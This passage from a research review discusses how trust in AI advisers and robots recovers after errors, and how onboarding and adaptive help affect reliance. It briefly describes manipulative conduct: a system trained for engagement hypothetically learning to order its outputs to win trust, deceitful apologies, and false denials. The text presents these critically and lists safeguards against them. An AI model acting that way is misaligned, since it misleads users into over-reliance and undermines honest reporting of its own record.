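Trust can also return without any special effort, as it did in Kahr and colleagues' legal task and Ebinger and colleagues' driving simulator once the system was working properly again. An experiment on apologies therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same failure but gets no apology. Otherwise, researchers may credit the apology for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

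### A robot that fails and then succeeds

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, tested whether a robot can regain trust by performing well, without saying anything. The 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, they bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

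In the first video, some people saw the robot fail, others saw it fail and then correct the failure, and the rest saw it succeed. Everyone then saw it succeed twice. Nobody had seen the robot before, so the study does test failure at first contact.

Scores fell by an average of 3.4 points when the robot pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, and by 2.5 when it froze. They hardly changed when it threw away a reusable flask instead of the bottle, a mistake that 42% of the people who saw it took for a success. The evidence that the types of failure differed in their effect was weak after correction for multiple tests. When the robot completed the task later in the same video, the failure made no detectable difference to scores.

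After the two further successes, 310 of the 326 participants favoured the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Only 145 participants had seen an uncorrected failure, but even if all 16 exceptions came from that group, 89% of the group would still have done so.

Those 145 people still had a lower average score than everyone else, 3.88 compared with 4.58. The two groups had seen different records, so this gap doesn't show that the bad start had a lasting effect. By the Bayesian standard, someone who starts with no view should expect the robot to succeed 60% of the time after one failure and two successes, and 80% after three successes. Testing whether the gap closes would require a longer series of videos.

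Participants had money at stake in the earlier bets but not in the final judgement, and doing better than a coin toss is an easy standard to meet. Everyone also had to watch both successes, so selective sampling couldn't keep anyone's trust low.

### Improvements that users can't see

Good performance can restore trust only if people notice it, and without laboratory results, Elena might not notice that her program had improved.

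Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied an AI whose answers people could check in some cases but not others. The 300 participants saw either shapes or animals and judged whether a simulated AI had named each of 30 pictures correctly. Half the pictures were familiar, such as circles or cats, and the rest were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the ptarmigan. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Participants were never told the correct answers.

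Participants used the AI's performance on familiar shapes to judge its answers about unfamiliar ones. The odds that they would accept its answer about an unfamiliar shape were 1.62 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly. This is sensible if the AI is about equally good at both, but it could badly mislead someone using a program that identifies common moles well and rare ones poorly.

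Participants who received no message about the errors regained only some of their trust when the AI improved. Pareek and colleagues argue that recovery can stall when people can't tell that a system has got better. That seems likely, but this experiment doesn't test it, because everyone could see the improvement on the familiar pictures.

A partial recovery may also be correct. After the first 10 pictures, an ideal learner who could check every picture would expect the AI to be right 75% of the time. That estimate would fall to 50% after 20 pictures and rise to 59% after all 30. To return to 75%, the learner would need a reason to think that the AI had changed and that its old errors no longer counted.

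### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

A message can supply that reason. Researchers have borrowed most types of message from studies of how people make up after one person lets another down, and each targets a different belief:

| Message | What Elena's program might display | Belief it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "Sorry, I got that mole wrong." | The program or its makers don't care about the harm |
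| Explanation | "A hair across the mole confused the analysis." | The same error could happen on any mole |
| Promise | "I will do better next time." | Future labels will be as bad as past ones |
| Denial | "The label was right. The laboratory mixed up the samples." | The program caused the failure |
| Update notice | "A new version has replaced the one that made this error." | The old record still applies |

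Real messages often combine these. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology, including regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility and a promise. Two experiments on apologies may therefore test quite different messages.

Pareek and colleagues showed most participants an apology, a promise, a denial or an update notice before the last ten pictures. The update notice worked best. People who read it rated their trust about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who got no message, and their trust rose above its level before the errors. A promise worked no better than no message, and a denial worked worst.

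An ideal learner would also respond to the update notice, since it is a reason to disregard the old errors. But trust shouldn't have risen above its original level, because the AI was no more accurate than at the start.

Pareek and colleagues also consider the apology effective. It clearly did better than the denial, but the differences they report imply that it did better than silence by only about 0.3 points. A gap that small would not be significant in either task on its own.

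### Does it help to say sorry?

Other experiments on apologies conflict. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, count three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't and one in which it did further damage. Differences in how people see the robot may be part of the reason. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), the same two researchers found that apologies and denials worked better on people who thought the robot had more conscious experience. A participant in Pareek and colleagues' experiment wrote that the apology made no difference because "AI doesn't have feelings".

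OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a company's summary of a research paper, describes two experiments that measured reliance as well as confidence. Participants estimated people's weight or scored their attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates, then made a large error. Participants then received no apology, a simple apology, or one that gave a cause for the error.

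A simple apology from the AI didn't significantly restore either reliance or confidence. When the adviser made an error and apologised, the weight people gave its advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. Confidence did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human. That could explain why Rieger and colleagues found that an error lowered ratings of human and machine advisers about equally.

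On the weight task, people returned to the AI's advice more readily if the apology blamed something outside the AI than if it blamed the AI's own limitations. One suggested reason is that people think of an AI's ability as fixed, so an admitted limitation sounds permanent. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* reports an earlier experiment with 193 people that compared the same two kinds of blame in an investment game. According to Pareek and colleagues, blaming something external worked better for machine-like agents, while self-blame worked better for human-like ones.

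The two can be hard to tell apart. One of the "outside" causes was that the information given to the AI hadn't included similar images. An AI with that gap will probably get such images wrong again, whoever is to blame.

### Explanations

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, argue strongly for explanations as a way to restore trust. In their first experiment, 189 South Koreans who had invested in funds trusted an AI adviser slightly more than a human who gave identical advice (4.79 compared with 4.44 out of 7).

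In the second experiment, 294 people made imaginary investments over three rounds. The advice in the first round was good. In the second, about two-thirds of participants saw the fund they had chosen lose money. Half of these people then read why, for instance because biotech shares had fallen, along with guidance on how to treat later advice. Han and Ko report that trust recovered more between the second and third rounds among people who read the explanation. But the ratings from the first and last rounds, which pool people with human and AI advisers, show almost no benefit:

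| Group | Trust after round 1 | Trust after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Loss without explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |
| No loss | 4.60 | 4.88 |

If the people who read an explanation regained more trust but ended at the same level as those who didn't, their trust must have been lower after the second round, before they had read the explanation. Their larger recovery may therefore reflect only a larger drop. An anonymous peer reviewer of Han and Ko's paper also pointed out that the explanation might not matter by the third round. It could still have sped up the recovery, but participants didn't rate their trust again until that round was over.

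There is better evidence that explanations affect behaviour. TU Dortmund describes an experiment in which 261 people used a conversational AI that failed. Apologies and follow-up questions restored stated trust about as well as explanations did, but people who received explanations were more likely to keep using the system. The 162 participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, though this preference doesn't show that they would rely on the chatbot again.

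### Repeated failures

Trust is easy to restore after a single error, because later successes soon outnumber it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) followed people through 60 simulated deliveries of medicine in a hospital. For each delivery, participants either sent a robot on its own or steered it themselves. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made on its own. After each failure, it displayed a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

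The researchers fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low and can change after each delivery. From people's choices, they estimated these probabilities:

| Event | Low trust becomes high | High trust stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21% | 100% |
| Failure, long explanation | 10% | 74% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 4% | 67% |
| Failure, short explanation | 0% | 83% |
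| Failure, denial | 0% | 88% |

One successful delivery was about twice as likely to restore trust as the best message. Among the messages, the long explanation worked best for people who had lost trust, and the denial worked best for people who still had it.

Over many deliveries, preventing a loss of trust can matter more than repairing it. Based on the table, someone who always sent the robot on its own would have high trust about 84% of the time with denials and 74% of the time with long explanations.

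These estimates come from only 16 people, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample. An apology with a promise kept trust high 67% of the time, but no group saw a failure without a message, so giving no message might have worked better or worse.

Denial worked well here but badly in Pareek and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because only in that experiment could participants check whether the denial was true. They had just watched the AI misname shapes they knew, and one asked, "Who is to blame if not it?!" The delivery robot blamed causes participants couldn't verify, such as wrong room information or an absent patient. If this is the reason, denial works best where people can't tell whether it is true.

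When people with low trust steered the robot themselves, their trust stayed low every time, as selective sampling would predict.

### How much of this concerns first use?

Most of these experiments let people build up some trust before the failure:

| Study | Was the failure at first use? | Was there a group with no message? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violette and colleagues | Yes | No group had one | Bets |
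| Pareek and colleagues | No, after ten mostly correct answers | Yes | Trust ratings |
| Han and Ko | No, after a good round | Yes | Ratings and stated intentions |
| OwnYourAI | No, after accurate estimates | Yes | Weight on advice and confidence |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | Partly, as some practice deliveries failed | No | Choices to send the robot |

There is little direct evidence on whether an apology or explanation can restore trust after a failure at first use, because the only clean test of such a failure included neither. Repair might be easier than in a long relationship, because a new user has little evidence about the system and a few successes can outweigh one error. It might also be harder, because someone whose first case went wrong has no earlier successes to remember and less reason to believe that the error was unusual.

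### When repair misleads people

Restored trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and the delivery robot arguably didn't. Participants earned 50 points if the robot succeeded on its own, lost 100 if it failed and earned 30 if they steered it themselves. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot was worth 12.5 points on average, so they would have scored more by always steering. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth sending. (Steering also took time and effort, which the points ignored.)

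By that measure, the messages that restored trust encouraged over-reliance. One of the long explanations was that a smudged camera had caused the failure and a staff member had cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again". But the robots' success rate stayed at 75% throughout.

Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that hide a robot's real fault, though they see no problem with denials that are true. The same standard should apply to explanations. OwnYourAI, however, suggests in its summary that a deceitful apology might be acceptable in some cases, such as when a navigation aid needs to keep its user calm. But a driver who believes a false excuse may go on to follow another wrong direction.

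Apologies raise a further objection, whether or not the system has improved. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots merely echo the form of human apologies and aren't the kind of agent that can apologize. Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, examines the worry that a robot's apology leads people to assign responsibility wrongly. If Elena's program apologizes for a missed melanoma, she may think less about the responsibility of the company that sold it.

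Pareek and colleagues' update notice was also scripted, since there was no real model to update, but the AI's accuracy did rise afterwards. A useful experiment would be to show the same notice to people whose AI improves and to people whose AI doesn't. If trust recovered equally in both groups, people would be relying on the notice over the AI's actual performance.

People who have stopped using a program can't see that it has improved, but a true message can bring them back. Suppose Elena has switched her program off after several errors and then reads that a new version has fixed the problem. She thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true. A repaired program would be right 95% of the time, and an unrepaired one only half the time. If she tries it again and the laboratory confirms the first five labels, she should be about 96% sure that the repair was real. If the first label is wrong,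 she should lower the chance to 9%. Without laboratory results, she would have little beyond the notice to go on, and it could keep her using an unrepaired program.

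## Can a first encounter be designed to give people accurate trust?

Apologies and update notices come after a failure, but designers and trainers can also act beforehand by telling people about a system's limits or letting them practise with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies for over-reliance into those that push users to weigh the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

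Either kind can make people more cautious without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose Elena and her program disagree on 20 moles, and the program is right about ten of them. She switches to its label 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She gets ten moles right, six by following good advice and four by rejecting bad advice. A warning then cuts her switch rate to 40%, again for right and wrong labels alike. Her over-reliance falls from 60% to 40%, but her under-reliance rises from 40% to 60%, so she still gets ten moles right and her calibration has not improved.

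The same warning would lower her score from 11 to 9 if the program were right in 15 of the disagreements, but raise it from 9 to 11 if it were right in only five. A blanket warning therefore helps only people who rely on a system too much overall. Higher reliance can also be misleading. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests may do well, but they are merely complying and may not recognise its mistakes.

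### Telling people what to expect

The simplest measure is to state a system's limits before anyone uses it. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested this with an email assistant that highlighted sentences that seemed to request a meeting. They set its accuracy at 50% because people in a pretest had expected about 75%. They designed three ways to prepare users: a dial showing the 50% figure, a few example sentences with the assistant's classification of each, and a slider that let users choose fewer or more highlights.

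In the first experiment, which had 116 people after exclusions, those who saw the dial put the assistant's accuracy at about 68% on average, compared with 79% for the rest. The dial brought expectations closer to the true figure, but people who had just read that figure still overestimated it by 18 points. They had tried the assistant on four emails beforehand, which may have given them a good opinion of it.

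In the second experiment, 325 people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Each version was right about ten of the emails. One raised eight false alarms and missed two meeting requests, and the other did the reverse. People thought the version with more false alarms was more accurate and were more willing to use it. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that ignoring a stray highlight takes less effort than finding a missed request and scheduling the meeting by hand.

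Preparation raised acceptance only for the version that missed most requests. People who had seen the dial, the examples or the slider rated their acceptance of it at 5.23 out of 7, compared with 4.56 for people who had seen none of them. The slider had the clearest effect, although random assignment seems to have determined the assistant's errors whatever setting people chose. Preparation did not significantly change how accurately people handled the emails.

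One reason may be that people can't tell from "50% accurate" when to be careful. The version that missed most requests was right five times out of seven when it highlighted an email, but only five times out of 13 when it didn't. Its users should have trusted the highlights and read the other emails closely, while users of the other version should have done the reverse.

Honest descriptions may still be worth giving, because drivers who read a flattering account of cruise control lost trust in it and didn't regain it.

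### Practising with a system's mistakes

People might learn more from seeing a system's errors than from reading its accuracy as a percentage. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI that was right 80% of the time gave them advice and highlighted the words that had most influenced that advice.

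Everyone judged ten reviews, and 177 of the participants then did a debugging exercise with eight more. They marked whether the AI's advice was right, corrected its highlights and saw what they had missed. The other 57 judged eight ordinary reviews without feedback. Everyone then judged a final ten. He and colleagues hoped that debugging would teach people when to doubt the AI. Their published measures imply these changes among the people who did the exercise:

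| | First ten reviews | Last ten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switch rate | 34% | 28% |
| Over-reliance | 36% | 39% |
| Under-reliance | 62% | 70% |

People followed the AI less often, but they rejected more of its good advice, and the share of bad advice among what they accepted did not fall.

The drop in switching came mainly from cases where the AI was right. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, though tiredness may have contributed.

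The exercise also made the AI look less accurate than it was, because the AI was right in only four of the eight debugging cases. He and colleagues chose this rate to encourage a critical attitude without revealing the AI's true accuracy. Anyone who took the eight cases as typical would expect the AI to be right half the time. But participants had underestimated it from the start. Across all the groups, they thought it had been right about 5.8 times in the first ten reviews and again in the last ten, when the true figure was eight.

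He and colleagues warn trainers not to begin with a system's weaknesses. People who saw the wrong advice first reduced their switch rate from 39% to 29%, but the differences between the orders were not statistically significant. Everyone had used the AI for ten reviews before debugging began, so the experiment doesn't test a first encounter.

A fairer exercise would match the system's real success rate. For a program that is right 80% of the time, a trainer could mix eight successes with two errors. Choosing ten cases at random would be riskier, because about one set in nine would contain no errors. Two errors may be too few to show how a program fails, but the trainer could add more and explain that errors are rarer in normal use.

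### Teaching people where a system fails

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach people an AI's specific weaknesses. Their algorithm searched for groups of similar cases in which people should rely on the AI or on their own judgment, and a language model described each group.

In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. They first read a card that gave the AI's overall accuracy (78%), the average person's (72%) and the AI's accuracy in particular conditions, such as 62% when a photograph contained one to four lights. They then took a series of lessons. In each, they judged a photograph, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read about the group of photographs it came from. They later repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

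*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training made people more accurate with photographs, but not when a language model helped them answer exam questions. The paper argues that accuracy may be the wrong measure. Elena, for example, might learn that her program is unreliable on hairy moles and still have no better way to judge those moles.

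They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating its failures. No comparison group answered twice without the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again. The lessons also made people worse on some topics. For machine learning questions, their accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit.

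### Adjusting the help as trust changes

The same introduction can leave one person too trusting and another too wary. *Adjust for Trust* tests an assistant that changes its behaviour according to the user's trust. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. After each of 30 problems, both groups learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

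Extreme ratings went with poor decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers used the latest rating to decide what the assistant would add to its next answer:

| Trust rating | Addition to the next answer |
|---|---|
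| 0 to 4 | A short argument that the answer is right |
| 5 to 8 | Nothing |
| 9 or 10 | One or two reasons it might be wrong |

If Elena rated her trust at 9 after the program's three early successes, its fourth label would come with a reason for doubt.

Supporting arguments reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when it was high. The researchers also added the two rates together, to check that one hadn't fallen at the other's expense, and the total fell too. They then repeated the test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group:

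| | Ordinary help | Adjusted help |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Sum of the two rates when trust was low or high | 84% | 68% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Unlike debugging, this made people better at telling good advice from bad. Timing seems to have mattered, because doctors became less accurate when they saw supporting arguments on every problem. Making people wait ten seconds before their final answer also helped when trust was high. A message falsely claiming that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

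The groups were small, and most of the low-trust cases could have come from a few very distrustful people. The added arguments may also have changed later ratings, so the low-trust cases in the two groups may have come from different kinds of people. Across all disagreements, the benefits were smaller but mostly in the same direction.

A more basic problem is that the trigger depends on how much people trust the AI, not on whether it deserves that trust. If Elena's program were correct 95% of the time, a rating of 9 would be about right, and constantly giving her reasons to doubt the program could lead her to reject correct labels.

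The method also requires people to rate their trust after every case, which few would tolerate for long. The researchers tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead, but none of their methods scored above 0.5 out of 1 at detecting low or high trust. The assistant can adjust only after it receives a rating, so it can correct a first impression only from the second case onward.

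In the main experiments, another language model wrote the supporting arguments, making a convincing case for whatever answer the AI had given, even a wrong one. A company could use the same technique to win over people who had good reason to doubt its product. The researchers oppose such uses and say people should know when an assistant is tracking their trust.

### Ordering outputs to win trust

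A provider could also raise trust by controlling when people see a system's mistakes. Freel and colleagues found that participants trusted an image classifier least after a severe mistake on the last image. They warn that a system could give its weaker answers early and finish with accurate ones, and that a system trained to maximise engagement might learn to do this without anyone planning it. They offer this as a hypothesis and didn't test it.

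Suppose a salesperson shows Elena 20 moles, and the program labels 16 correctly. Showing the four errors first could mislead her, because she would leave after watching 16 successes in a row, even though the score is still 80%. Showing successes first could also mislead her, since people who saw the kitchen tool's strengths first made more mistakes with it. A rule against ending on successes would therefore not be enough.

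Freel and colleagues list six warning signs and suggest a safeguard for each:

| Warning sign | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|
| Accurate outputs moved to the end | Timestamps and display in the original order |
| A confident summary at the end | Summaries that cover the whole interaction, including errors |
| Reassuring outputs timed for the end | Logs that record timing, and audits of them |
| Factual claims without sources | Citations and confidence intervals |
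| Hidden errors | Tamper-proof logs of errors, corrections and users' overrides |
| Training that rewards engagement or compliance | Audits of training goals and limits on what training can reward |

They also want regulators to consider how a system presents its outputs, as well as the field in which people use it. A system that counts as low-risk because it only recommends films could still use these techniques.

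A visible error history might help, because Herold and colleagues found that the order of successes and failures hardly mattered when people could see the whole record at once. But a log of outputs doesn't show which ones were wrong unless somebody checks them. Timestamps also wouldn't stop a salesperson from showing Elena 20 easy moles in their original order. An independent tester could prevent that by choosing the demonstration cases at random and publishing the program's score on a much larger set.

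### When nobody controls the first task

These methods suit a program with one job. Elena's supplier can choose her practice moles, but a chatbot's maker can't know whether her first request will be for a letter to a patient, a holiday plan or advice on a drug dose. Stringham and colleagues observe that people who see language models write poems and answer intricate questions then assume the models can easily do simple arithmetic. That example is now dated, but success at one task can still be a poor guide to performance on another.

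Suppose a chatbot gets 99% of letters right but only 70% of dose questions. If Elena starts with ten letters, there is a 90% chance that she will see no errors. Her good opinion of its letters will be accurate, but she will have learned little about how well it answers dose questions.

Practice is even harder to design when answers aren't simply right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a chatbot's answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that people also use chatbots for emotional support and relationship advice. A trainer would struggle to put together a representative set of successes and errors for those uses.

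The weaknesses worth teaching also change from one model to the next. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5-turbo, which accounted for 38% of its errors, but only one for the newer GPT-4o, which accounted for 11%. Someone who had learned the older model's weaknesses would be wary of the newer one on several types of problem it usually solved, and would be unprepared for most of the errors it still made.

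A company could instead give its warnings when a user first brings up a new kind of task. Elena would then read about the chatbot's record on drug doses when she first asked about one, even if she had been using it for letters for months. For this to work, the chatbot would have to recognise the type of question, and the company would have to remeasure the chatbot's accuracy on such questions after every update.
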